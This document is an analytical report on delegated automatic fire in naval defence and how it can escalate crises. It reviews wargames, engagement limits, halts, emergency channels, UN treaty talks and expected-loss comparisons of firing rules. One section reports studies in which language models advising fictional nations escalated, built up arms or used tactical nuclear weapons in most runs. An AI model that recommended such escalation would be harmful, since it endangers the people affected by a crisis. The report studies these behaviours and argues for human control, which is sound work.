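According to The Forge, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg used simulated wargames, surveys and discussions to compare how armed forces react to losing a drone or a crewed aircraft in similar situations. Participants tended to retaliate less aggressively for the loss of a drone, which suggests that drones have a stabilising effect. Donald Trump's decision in 2019 to cancel an airstrike that would have killed people in retaliation for the loss of a drone fits that result.

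Lin-Greenberg's drones were remotely controlled, so his experiments show the effect of removing the crew but do not directly test the effect of letting a machine decide. The Forge's account gives the direction of the effect but not its size or the number of participants.

Jonathan Panter argues, by contrast, that commanders may take risks they would otherwise avoid if nobody's life is at stake, a problem economists call moral hazard. In 2023 a Russian fighter tried to dump fuel on an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea and collided with it. Panter thinks the Russian commanders probably expected no severe American response because the drone had no crew. The United States did not strike back, so the incident also fits Lin-Greenberg's finding that governments react less strongly to the loss of a drone.

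Lin-Greenberg and Panter can both be right because they describe different steps. Lin-Greenberg's participants had already lost an aircraft and only had to choose a response, while Panter is concerned with how often an opponent attacks. Suppose a navy that flies crewed aircraft suffers 2 attacks in ten years, each with a 40% chance of causing serious retaliation. The expected number of serious retaliations is 0.8. If the navy switches to drones and the chance falls to 5%, the expected number is lower with 12 attacks (0.6) but higher with 20 (1.0). Nobody appears to have measured how much more often opponents attack drones, and whether drones make a crisis safer could depend on it.

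The Forge supports Panter's view, but it cites only incidents in which someone did attack or risk a drone. To show that the absence of a crew made the difference, it would also need data on how often commanders left crewed aircraft alone in similar circumstances.

### A randomised crisis in 2023

In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two crisis games with 29 national-security professionals, each with at least ten years' experience. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the design. All the players advised Green, a nuclear-armed state whose ally, Orange, had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. The designers fixed Purple's moves in advance so that the crisis worsened in each of three rounds, whatever the players did.

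CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups. Both received the same information, except that only one group's intelligence estimate showed how advanced Purple's artificial intelligence was compared with Green's.

Each player first chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, economic, informational and military options. In the second round, Purple fired missiles at bases in Orange and killed four of Green's military advisers. In the third, Purple attacked both countries with conventional weapons and hit Green's early-warning radars. Players then chose military responses, said which part of Purple's military network they would target, and rated the risk of nuclear escalation.

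The two groups did not differ significantly in their overall strategy, the average severity of their first responses, their preferred targets or their estimates of nuclear risk. In the last round, however, players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes, while the others chose stronger conventional attacks, arguing that greater force would make up for their lack of knowledge and persuade Purple to stop.

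CSIS overstates its results when it says they contradict the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The experiment did not compare a crisis with AI to one without it, and Purple's AI never fired at anything by itself. The experiment varied the players' knowledge, and the one significant difference suggests that uncertainty about an opponent's automation can be dangerous.

The sample is also too small for the other results to be reassuring. With about 15 players in each group and a choice that splits people evenly, the groups would have to differ by about 36 percentage points to reach the usual standard of significance. The significant result could also be luck, since six independent comparisons with no real effects would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one. Players also discussed their choices with their group, so one persuasive player could have shifted several answers.

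### A ship-defence system in the Taiwan Strait

A larger game, from researchers at Stanford and the Hoover Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative, comes closest to the frigate's problem (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, *Human vs. Machine*, 2024). Its 214 players had military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds and worked in 48 teams. Each team advised the American president during a fictional crisis in 2026. Chinese fishing boats serving as a maritime militia were manoeuvring dangerously close to an American aircraft-carrier group, whose crews were overworked and struggling to interpret their rules of engagement.

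The carrier group had a new AI system that could link and control the defences of all its ships. It could fire by itself or leave the final decision to a human, and according to the briefing, full autonomy made it 25–30% more effective in combat. Teams recommended rules for using the system, which could allow automatic fire, let the AI choose targets while a human decided whether to fire, leave both decisions to humans, or tell the ships to hold fire under various conditions.

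The researchers randomly assigned each team to read that the AI judged threats correctly either 70–85% or 95–99% of the time, and that the crew either was well trained on the system or had only basic training. Neither the AI's accuracy nor the crew's training had a statistically significant effect on what the human teams recommended.

The result for accuracy is worrying, because in 100 encounters the less accurate system would misjudge 15 to 30 contacts and the more accurate one 1 to 5. But teams may have reasoned that even a 1% error rate was too high for automatic fire near fishing boats, or that a human check made either system acceptable. With about 24 teams on each side of the comparison, the game may also have been too small to detect a difference of 20 percentage points.

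In the second part, the president had used the system regardless of the teams' advice. After three days and hundreds of incidents, a destroyer in the AI-controlled defence network opened fire on militia boats and caused heavy Chinese casualties. The teams learned that the system had not worked as intended, and they had to plan the American response. For some teams, China called for calm, while for others it was using the incident to take control of the sea and air around Taiwan. China's response did affect the teams' choices.

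Teams that had made aggressive choices in the first part did so again 94% of the time, compared with 65% for teams that had made de-escalatory ones. However, the definition of aggressive is broad and includes defending against an attack, gathering foreign intelligence and even leaving both targeting and firing to humans, so a high score doesn't mean that most teams wanted a war.

The game's main weakness for studying interpretation is that everyone played the side that made the mistake. Teams knew that the shooting was a malfunction, and the researchers had scripted China's reaction. A version with players on the Chinese side who saw only the casualties would show how often a victim believes the other side's explanation.

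### Advice from language models

Other researchers have replaced the players with large language models. An early study by Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that models acting for fictional nations tended to escalate and build up arms. Lamparth and colleagues tested three OpenAI models from the same period in the Taiwan Strait game and found that the models matched the human teams on about half of the 21 possible actions. Telling a model that its players were all strict pacifists or all aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. In a separate Taiwan simulation, the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) reported AI advice that was more defensive than the human team's. More recently, Kenneth Payne found that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of his simulations. But in League and Dawson's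 *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), two nuclear-armed model players avoided war until the researchers told one to settle a border dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times and let the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they can't say which feature explains the difference from Payne's result.

These findings have little bearing on the frigate's delegated rule. A language model's strategic recommendations can depend on its training text, instructions and assigned goals, and a person can reject them. The delegated rule fires when sensor readings meet fixed limits, whether or not the crisis is worth a war. The two could still interact if a model advised a government on when to switch such rules on. In the Taiwan game, for example, GPT-3.5 recommended automatic fire more often than GPT-4o did. Both models are now well out of date,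 so their recommendations are a poor guide to those of current models.

### Players without a deadline or a war

The games share a problem that larger samples wouldn't solve. Their designers had to invent the technology, so they also decided how well it worked. Laoshi gives odd advice and the Taiwan Strait system fires on fishing boats because the people running the games needed an incident for players to respond to. Players can show how they would respond to such a failure, but not how likely it is.

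Players also don't face the consequences of the attacks they order. League and Dawson point out that games encourage players to act far more than real life does, which could exaggerate escalation. Games could also understate it, because a calm player in a seminar room may be more patient than an exhausted officer whose friends have just died.

For delegated rules, the most important gap in these games is time pressure. Players discussed their choices as a group or worked through a list of options, and none had to stop a machine within ten seconds. To test whether speed causes escalation, researchers could run twice as many games of the same crisis, with machines that reply in 2 seconds in half of them and in 2 minutes in the other half. The games would also need real people on both sides, each unsure whether the other had ordered the shot.

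## Limits that slow or contain automated responses

Commanders can restrict what a machine may do without waiting for better wargames. They can write some limits, such as a list of permitted targets, into the delegated rule. Others, such as an emergency line between governments, need the opponent's cooperation.

### What a commander can limit

Under GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time or have it disable itself, and should ensure it can't significantly change its own mission parameters, for instance by learning during the mission. The draft mainly addresses the law of war, but the same limits can contain escalation.

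| Limit | What it helps to prevent | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming munitions only | Automatic retaliation | The launcher survives to fire again | The system labels an aircraft as a missile |
| Area | Spread to other waters or states | The opponent can attack from just outside | The two states disagree about the border |
| Duration of a search | Attacks on whatever wanders in later | Targets that appear late escape | The wrong target arrives early |
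| Number and rate of shots | Many wrong engagements from one fault | A large salvo exceeds the limit | Decoys use up the allowance |
| Required confidence | Shots on weak evidence | Some real missiles score too low | Scores are too high in unfamiliar conditions |
| Warning or non-lethal step first | Killing a pilot who would have turned away | Several seconds, and surprise | The pilot mistakes the warning for an attack |
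| Authority that expires | Shots under outdated orders | Protection may lapse during an attack | Officers renew it out of habit |
| Safe state when the link fails | Attacks that nobody can recall | Jamming can disarm the weapon | A false signal makes the link seem to work |

The area a weapon has to search can grow with time. CNAS describes the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the early 1980s, which flew to its target's estimated position and, if it found nothing there, searched the area the ship could have reached since the launch. A ship moving at 15 metres per second could be anywhere within 9 kilometres after ten minutes and within 18 kilometres after twenty. The search area grows from about 250 to 1,000 square kilometres, so doubling the time puts roughly four times as many neutral ships at risk of being hit by mistake.

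A limit on the number of engagements works well against a repeated fault. In the earlier example, a faulty system made six wrong engagements before the frigate's crew stopped it, and five ships with the same fault made 30. If the rule allowed only two engagements before an officer had to renew permission, the totals would fall to two and ten. But if eight real missiles arrived together, the system could not engage six of them until the officer renewed permission. An opponent who knew the limit could also use it up by sending two cheap drones just ahead of the real attack.

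An expiry time limits how long a rule stays active after the political situation changes. If a truce begins at a random moment during an eight-hour authorisation, the rule stays active for an average of four hours into the truce. A one-hour authorisation cuts that average to 30 minutes, but the captain has to renew it every hour instead of every eight. When the rule expires, the ship's defences should probably revert to human approval rather than switch off.

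A warning helps only if someone can respond to it. A radio call or a flare can prompt a pilot to turn away, but the frigate gains nothing by warning a contact that is certainly a missile. Decoys are more widely useful. A cloud of metal strips can lure a missile away and does no harm if the contact turns out to be an airliner, so the ship can release one automatically on evidence too weak to justify firing an interceptor.

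The best safe state depends on what the machine is protecting. If an uncrewed escort boat holds all fire whenever it loses its link, an opponent can stop it from firing by jamming the link. But if it keeps operating as before, nobody can intervene when it makes a mistake. A compromise is to let it intercept missiles heading for itself or the convoy and suspend every other permission until the link returns.

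In a CNAS paper, the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work objects to requiring a human stop control for every weapon. He gives the example of a bomb that releases 40 small munitions, each finding its own armoured vehicle within seconds. Supervising them would take 40 operators, and commanders who had to provide that many might switch to unguided bombs that harm more civilians. This is a good argument against supervising each munition, but a weaker one against a stop control for the frigate's rule. A human chose the bomb's group of targets moments earlier, whereas the rule may run for hours and apply to contacts nobody expected.

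### The same delay against two missiles

Another option is to make the machine wait while an officer confirms the shot. The time budget shows how much of the frigate's response time a 10-second wait would use.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decision time | 64 s | 14 s |
| Left after a 10-second confirmation | 54 s | 4 s |
| Successive shots with no delay | 5 | 2 |
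| Successive shots after one 10-second delay | 4 | 1 |

The delay takes about a sixth of the decision time against the slower missile and about seven tenths against the faster one, and it would take all of the time against a missile travelling at 1,080 metres per second. A one-second delay would use less of the decision time but would give the officer no useful time to think, even when a minute was available. No single delay suits both missiles, which is one reason the five-second minimum proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation needs exemptions.

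The ship could instead calculate a delay for each contact. If the captain wants to keep enough time for two shots, the system could wait for an officer's decision for 55 seconds on the slower missile, less than one second on the faster one, and about seven minutes on a drone flying at 50 metres per second.

This calculation assumes that the contact keeps its speed, but some anti-ship missiles cruise slowly and accelerate near the target. If a missile approached at 300 metres per second and sped up to 900 at 20 kilometres from the frigate, the frigate would have time for only one shot after its radar measured the change. The captain could keep a larger reserve when he or she has reason from intelligence to think that the opponent has such missiles, but this would shorten the wait for every contact that might be one.

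### Fast interception, slow retaliation

Navies have long delegated missile interception to automatic systems such as the Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980 (Sari 2026). A commander can allow automatic interception and still require a human decision before the ship attacks whoever launched the missile.

This division keeps most of the time that delegation saves, because the frigate must hit the missile within seconds, but its officers can usually take several minutes to decide whether to attack the patrol ship that fired it. The division also removes the strongest feedback between the two forces. In the earlier model, two automatic systems exchanged 30 responses in the first minute. If officers take five minutes to approve a counterattack, the frigate's only responses in that first minute are interceptions, which do not harm the patrol ship.

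The frigate benefits even if the other navy keeps its own retaliation automatic, because a machine-speed loop requires both sides to respond at that speed. The patrol ship's system might still fire again if it were programmed to treat the interception of its own missile as a hostile act, but that would be an unusually aggressive rule.

The main drawback is that the launcher can keep firing while people decide. The frigate could even sink before its officers decide, although its navy could still retaliate with other ships. The delay also makes the threat of retaliation less credible if the opponent expects the officers to hesitate.

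### When the launcher is the better target

A drone swarm is a hard test for this division, because a ship can run out of interceptors long before the attacker runs out of cheap drones. Suppose a boat 15 kilometres from a frigate carries 60 drones and launches one every 10 seconds. The frigate's missile needs 50 seconds to reach the boat. If the machine fires back immediately, the boat launches 5 drones before it sinks. If an officer takes two minutes to approve the attack, the boat launches 17.

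Waiting for human approval therefore means the frigate must use 12 more interceptors, assuming one per drone. That is manageable for a ship that carries 32, but not for one with only 10 left. If the boat launches all 60 drones at once, immediate retaliation doesn't help, because sinking the boat stops none of them. The case for automatic retaliation is strongest when the opponent launches gradually and the defender is short of ammunition.

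Even then, the officer doesn't have to approve each shot. After seeing the first drones leave it, the officer could select the boat as a target and let the machine choose when to fire and how many missiles to use. By the Pentagon's definition, this attack would be semi-autonomous because an operator selected the specific boat. The officer could also check whether it was a fishing boat with a crew aboard, or whether the drones were really coming from a lorry on the shore behind it. Striking the lorry would mean attacking the other state's territory.

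Crewed aircraft are also difficult because a fighter can launch several missiles at once. The ship is safer if it shoots down the fighter before it launches, but the pilot may only be bluffing. If the fighter carries four missiles, each with a 10% chance of getting past the frigate's defences, and the captain waits until the pilot fires all four, the chance of at least one hit is 34%. If the defences stop only half the missiles, the chance is 94%.

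Given these figures, the captain should be surer of an attack before firing first when the ship's defences are good. If a hit on the ship counts as 100 units of harm and killing a pilot who was bluffing counts as 50, the earlier threshold formula gives about 60% with the good defences and 35% with the weak ones. Good automatic interceptors thus make it safer to leave decisions about aircraft to people.

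The division still depends on the machine telling aircraft from missiles, which a Patriot battery failed to do when it shot down a British Tornado. A cautious captain could let the system fire without confirmation only at contacts that no crewed aircraft could resemble, such as one flying at 900 metres per second just above the waves. An officer would confirm everything else, including the slower missile, for which there is a minute to decide.

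### Automatic halts

An automatic halt would suspend a delegated rule when something abnormal happened, much as an exchange briefly stopped trading during the 2010 market crash. The trigger could be more than three engagements in a minute, a disagreement between two ships about the same contact, or the first shot at anything that might carry a crew. Friendly pilots, such as those USS *Gettysburg* fired on in 2024, could also have a coded signal that halts a ship's fire. However, an opponent who copied the signal could switch off the ship's defences.

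A real attack can look much like a fault. Suppose that on any day in a crisis, a fault and a real salvo each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing four engagements in a minute. A halt triggered by that rate of fire would be right about half the time. If a war raises the chance of a salvo to 1 in 10, the halt would be right only about 1% of the time. A halt that makes sense in a crisis could be disastrous if nobody changes the setting when the war begins.

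An opponent who knows about the pause can plan an attack around it. If a fourth engagement within a minute triggers a 30-second halt, the opponent can send four cheap drones and time a fast missile to come over the horizon just as the halt begins. The frigate has only 14 seconds to fire at that missile, and the halt would last longer than that. Against the slower missile, the frigate would still have 34 of its 64 seconds.

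The navy could make the length of the pause random or keep the trigger secret, but a secret halt does nothing to reassure the other side. A better defence would be to pause only retaliation and shots at distant contacts, while interceptors kept firing at any missile that left less than, say, 15 seconds to decide. The opponent would gain little from triggering this halt. However, some wrong engagements would continue if the fault made harmless contacts look like fast missiles.

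If five escorts run the same software and halt fire for the same reason, the tankers they guard could lose all their protection at once, much as some shares lost almost all their buyers in the 2010 flash crash. A fleet could stagger the halts so that some ships always keep firing, but if the cause is a shared fault, those ships will keep making the same mistake.

A halt by both navies would be more valuable than a halt by one, but harder to trust, because a government that expects to win might ignore it. Agreeing to halt only retaliation would require less trust, because each ship could still defend itself if the other side cheated. Each navy could also see whether the other had stopped launching weapons, which is much easier than checking its code.

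### Rules for encounters at sea

Governments have agreed before on how to keep naval encounters from escalating. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, after years of collisions and near misses. It barred ships from aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's passing ships, and aircraft from simulating attacks on them. Each side also had to announce dangerous activities on the high seas, usually three to five days ahead, and naval officers met every year to review incidents. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet.

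Such rules could be even more useful when the decision to fire is automated. An officer may recognise a mock attack as a bluff, but the frigate's system detects only a fast, low contact on a collision course. If pilots stop making mock attacks, the system has fewer chances to mistake one for a real attack. Advance notice of an exercise would also help the crew recognise a target drone that had strayed from it.

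In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would be a forum for sharing information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning, and could build on the existing dialogue between the United States and China about maritime incidents. He says such measures are no panacea but sees a shared interest in avoiding accidental war, citing the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on keeping nuclear weapons under human control.

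A focus on machine learning would make the agreement too narrow for delegated rules, because it might not cover a mistaken engagement by an older, rule-based system such as Patriot. It would be better to cover any system that can fire without a new human decision. The two navies could then tell each other how close an aircraft may come before automatic defences might fire, and agree on a radio call for a crew that has lost control of a drone.

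An agreement of this kind helps only those who want to avoid a fight. A government that uses close passes to intimidate its neighbours may not want to give them up, and an armed group such as the Houthis would not be a party to the agreement. The 1972 agreement also relied on two professional navies that could discipline their captains, whereas a fishing militia may be harder to control.

### Emergency channels

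Rules for encounters apply before a shot is fired, and an emergency channel is most useful afterward. A message between governments takes minutes at best, so it can't interrupt two machines that respond to each other every 2 seconds. It can arrive in time if both navies leave retaliation to people, which is another advantage of separating retaliation from interception.

The message also has to be believable. In an earlier example, a government that had just received a threat estimated a 77% chance that the attack on its drone was ordered by the frigate's government. If an apology is equally likely whether or not the attack was deliberate, it doesn't change that estimate. Suppose the frigate also switches off its radar and sails away, and the drone's government thinks this is five times as likely after a mistake as after an order. The estimate then falls to 40%. Governments that agree on a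 channel could also specify such steps in advance, so that both sides know what they mean.

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a communication channel for AI incidents after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping (AFP, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where Beijing writes "AI". Both governments promise the channel and further talks in or by November.

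The planned US-China channel for AI incidents may not cover a warship's mistakes. Specialists interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expected it to deal with events such as an AI agent breaking into the other country's computers, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. One of them, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on when to notify each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

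Many details were still missing in mid-November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, but public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. These details matter because the channel only helps if someone answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

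### What the treaty talks decided

A treaty could make some of these limits compulsory, but none will do so soon. The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. Countries instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision.

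The expert group may still recommend a binding protocol at the end of those two years (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target humans, and to restrict the others.

Negotiators had already removed references to predictability and reliability from the expert group's final report in September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), which says Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text. The negotiators also narrowed the report's scope from international law in general to the law that governs conduct in war. A rule could satisfy that law and still be dangerous in a crisis,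 because shooting down a military drone might start a war even if it harms no civilians.

Some governments also want to decide for themselves how to apply any limits. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said at a preparatory meeting that states should choose their own forms and methods of human control. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey interprets the September text as permitting autonomous functions, including self-protection, within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. On that reading, the frigate could keep its delegated rule, and its government would decide how tightly to limit that rule.

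## How to weigh speed against escalation before fielding

If each government decides how tightly to limit its own delegated rules, its navy needs a way to compare those rules before a ship sails. The benefit of a faster rule is fairly easy to measure in seconds gained and missiles stopped, but the harm depends partly on how another government reacts to a mistake, which the navy can't measure on a test range.

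### Seven steps

An assessment could follow the seven steps in the table. Armed forces already take some of them routinely, while others are still proposals.

| Step | What planners would write down for the frigate | Practice or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the threat and the time it allows | A missile at 900 m/s leaves 14 seconds, and one at 300 m/s leaves 64 | Established practice |
| 2. List candidate rules | Human approval, supervised automatic fire, fully automatic fire, or a second radar that makes automatic fire unnecessary | Navies write such rules already, but comparing them by escalation is a proposal |
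| 3. Estimate missed threats and wrong engagements | Error rates for each rule and each kind of contact | Established in weapons testing |
| 4. Trace likely replies | What the other navy might do after losing a drone, a fighter or an airliner | Common in war planning, a proposal for weapon reviews |
| 5. Test the rules | Trials against people who try to fool the system, and simulated fights with another automated force | US policy requires the trials; the simulated fights are a proposal |
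| 6. Decide who may change the settings | Which officer may switch to automatic fire, add targets or approve new software | Established in outline |
| 7. Set conditions for withdrawal | The error or political event that ends the rule | US policy requires monitoring; fixed limits are a proposal |

RAND made the broadest of these proposals in its 2020 report on the East Asia wargame, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which called for evaluating the escalatory potential of new systems and new operating concepts. Operating concepts matter because a review of the hardware alone would miss the captain's switch from human approval to automatic fire, which leaves the frigate's radar and interceptors unchanged.

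If the first two steps show that the crew has enough time without automatic fire, planners can stop there. Planners who compare only three ways of firing will recommend one of them, so the list should also include alternatives such as the second radar.

### Three rules for the same ship

Suppose the planners compare three rules for contacts that approach the frigate. They assume that 5% of these contacts are attacks, that every missed attack sinks the ship, and that sinking counts as a loss of 100. The other figures are assumptions too.

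| Rule | Attacks missed | Wrong engagements when there is no attack | Missed attacks per 1,000 contacts | Wrong engagements per 1,000 contacts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human approval | 40% | 0.1% | 20 | 0.95 |
| Supervised automatic | 15% | 0.5% | 7.5 | 4.75 |
| Fully automatic | 5% | 2% | 2.5 | 19 |

Let L be the cost of a wrong engagement, including any escalation that follows. The expected cost per contact is:

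0.05 × share of attacks missed × 100 + 0.95 × chance of a wrong engagement × L

This comes to 2 + 0.00095L for human approval, 0.75 + 0.00475L for supervised automatic fire and 0.25 + 0.019L for fully automatic fire.

Over 1,000 contacts, moving from supervised to fully automatic fire prevents 5 missed attacks, which reduces losses by 500, but adds 14.25 wrong engagements. The change is worthwhile if L, the loss from each wrong engagement, is below 500 / 14.25, or about 35. Moving from human approval to supervised automatic fire prevents 12.5 missed attacks, which reduces losses by 1,250, but adds 3.8 wrong engagements. That change is worthwhile if L is below 1,250 / 3.8, or about 329.

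| Cost of a wrong engagement (L) | Human approval | Supervised automatic | Fully automatic |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 2.01 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 2.10 | 1.23 | 2.15 |
| 500 | 2.48 | 3.13 | 9.75 |

Fully automatic fire is therefore best if a wrong engagement is no more than about a third as bad as losing the ship. Human approval is best if a wrong engagement is more than about three times as bad, and supervision is best in between.

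These limits also depend on how likely an attack is. If 1% of contacts are attacks instead of 5%, the limits fall from 35 and 329 to about 7 and 63. If 50% are attacks, they rise to about 667 and 6,250. With L at 100, the best choice is human approval at 1%, supervision at 5%, and full automation at 50%. This is another reason not to carry a wartime rule into a crisis.

The best choice also depends on how much time the officer has. An officer who misses 40% of attacks is probably facing fast missiles or a large salvo. If slower missiles gave the officer enough time to cut that to 16%, supervised automatic fire would never be the best choice. Full automation would be best for L below about 30, and human approval above that.

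### What a wrong engagement costs

Engineers can test the error rates, and intelligence officers can at least argue from evidence about the chance of an attack. L is the least certain number because it depends on decisions another government hasn't made yet. Tracing that government's likely replies breaks L into smaller guesses.

Suppose the staff expect that a navy that loses a drone would do no more than protest in 80% of cases, for a loss of 1. In 15% it would shoot down a drone in return, for a loss of 10, and in 5% it would begin an exchange of missiles, for a loss of 300. L is then 0.8 + 1.5 + 15, or about 17, so fully automatic fire has the lowest expected loss.

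For a crewed fighter, the staff might rate the harm from the same three replies at 20, 100 and 500, and their probabilities at 30%, 50% and 20%. L is then 156, which favours supervision. The frigate could have a different rule for each kind of contact, provided the machine can reliably tell a drone from a fighter.

A second group of officers could reach a different result from slightly different estimates, and neither group could prove the other wrong. If the second group puts the chance of a missile exchange after the loss of a drone at 15% and the chance of a protest at 70%, L rises from 17 to 47 and supervision becomes the better choice.

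Attacks that the defence fails to stop can also cause escalation. If losing the frigate has a 10% chance of starting a war that costs 10,000, the cost of losing it rises from 100 to 1,100. Both limits then rise elevenfold, to about 386 and 3,618. Planners who count escalation after a wrong engagement but not after a successful attack will favour human approval more than they should.

### Trials, simulations and games

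To be 95% confident that a system fires at fewer than 2% of harmless contacts, engineers need about 150 trials with such contacts in which it never fires. For 0.5% they need about 600, and for 0.1% about 3,000. Simulations can run that many trials cheaply, but the results apply only to the kinds of contact the engineers thought to include.

An opponent will look for situations that the tests left out. The Department of Defense requires tests to show that a weapon works against adaptive adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". One way to test this is to give a red team (people who play the attacker) time to study the system and change tactics after each trial.

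The red team's results could change the ranking of the three rules. Suppose the red team finds a flight path that the machine fails to recognise but a supervising officer would notice, so that full automation misses 20% of attacks instead of 5%. Full automation then misses more attacks and causes more wrong engagements than the supervised rule, so it is worse at any value of L. If the red team instead finds a decoy that raises full automation's wrong engagements from 2% to 10%, full automation is best only when L is below about 5.5.

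Engineers can't test against another navy's secret software, but they can simulate a range of opponents to find out which ones make a fight escalate. In the simple model of two automated forces, the fight dies away if the product of their reaction strengths is less than 1. If planners think the other navy's reaction strength could be as high as 2, they should keep the frigate's below 0.5. This method depends on having a believable upper limit for the opponent's reaction strength. The Pentagon's directive calls for "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which could cover such interactions, though it does not mention an opponent's automated systems.

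Wargames are more useful for finding replies the staff had not thought of than for estimating how likely those replies are. If 20 games of the same incident all end without a war, the true chance of war could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence. That is too imprecise for the frigate's comparison, where a difference of a few percentage points can decide which rule is best. But a single game in which the other side responds to the loss of a drone by seizing a tanker can reveal a reply that the assessment should include.

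A navy could run the game once for each candidate rule, with the same opening incident and real players on both sides. If players keep finding the same way for a rule to go wrong, the navy could change that rule.

### Who may change the settings

An assessment is of little use if a tired officer can switch to a different rule afterwards. Policy alone keeps some weapons semi-autonomous, as Just Security notes, so changing a setting can make an approved weapon behave in ways reviewers did not approve.

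It makes sense for restrictions to be easier to impose than to remove. For example, any officer on watch could return the frigate to requiring human approval to fire, while only the captain could switch it to supervised automatic fire. Switching to fully automatic fire, adding a class of targets or adding an ally to protect could require permission from fleet headquarters. The captain would need that permission in advance for threats that leave no time to ask.

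A rule should be issued with the assumptions behind it, as it would be in Devitt's advance control directive. A captain who doesn't know that planners expected 5% of contacts to be attacks can't tell when the planners' reasoning no longer applies.

The US directive contains some of these controls. Senior regional commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in ways its exemption doesn't cover. An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside the original approval.

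### When to withdraw a rule

Before anyone has a reason to defend a rule, a navy should decide which events would end it. For the frigate, these could include a truce, a new type of aircraft in the strait, a sharp rise in civil flights, or any untested software change. One wrong engagement should probably suspend the rule on every ship that uses the same software, at least for contacts that leave time for human approval.

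Near misses provide an earlier warning. If the supervising officer has to stop the machine from firing at something harmless, the machine has made an error even though nobody is hurt. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a Senate bill from Mark Kelly of Arizona, would require the Pentagon to collect such cases in a central database modelled on aviation safety reporting. The database would include occasions when a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if it never fired. These records would help planners replace some of their assumed error rates with measured ones.

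Current monitoring appears uneven. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Still, unless someone monitors a system after deployment, a navy won't have the evidence it needs to withdraw a rule.

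Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office responsible for helping had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised positions by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 actions in the department's responsible-AI plan were unfinished in April.

### What an average can hide

The expected-loss comparison treats a small chance of disaster as equal to a moderate loss. Suppose a wrong engagement causes a direct loss of 20 and carries a 0.1% chance of a war with a loss of 10,000. L is then 30, and fully automatic fire has the lowest average loss. But over 1,000 contacts, it has a 1.9% chance of starting a war through a wrong engagement, compared with about 0.1% under human approval.

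A minister could reasonably refuse the 1.9% whatever the average shows. Averages are a good guide for decisions a navy can repeat many times, because gains and losses even out, but a country may not recover from one large war. The figure for the harm from such a war is also little more than a guess. If it is 100,000 instead of 10,000, L becomes 120 and supervision becomes the best option. The minister's objection doesn't automatically favour human approval, though, because the 20 attacks that human approval misses could also start a war.

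Opponents can also change the figures. The comparison assumes a 5% chance of attack under every rule, but an opponent may attack more often if it knows that the frigate responds slowly. If the chance were 8% under human approval and still 5% under the supervised rule, supervision would remain the better choice until L reached about 640 instead of 329. An opponent might also send more harmless aircraft close to the ship to provoke a mistake, which would favour human approval. Planners should repeat the calculation for several opponents, including one that knows the rule.

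The objection about motives is harder to answer. An office that wants to buy an automatic system can lower its estimate of L from 40 to 30, and no trial could show that the change was wrong. It could also assume that human crews miss more attacks than they do, or test the machine only against simple targets.

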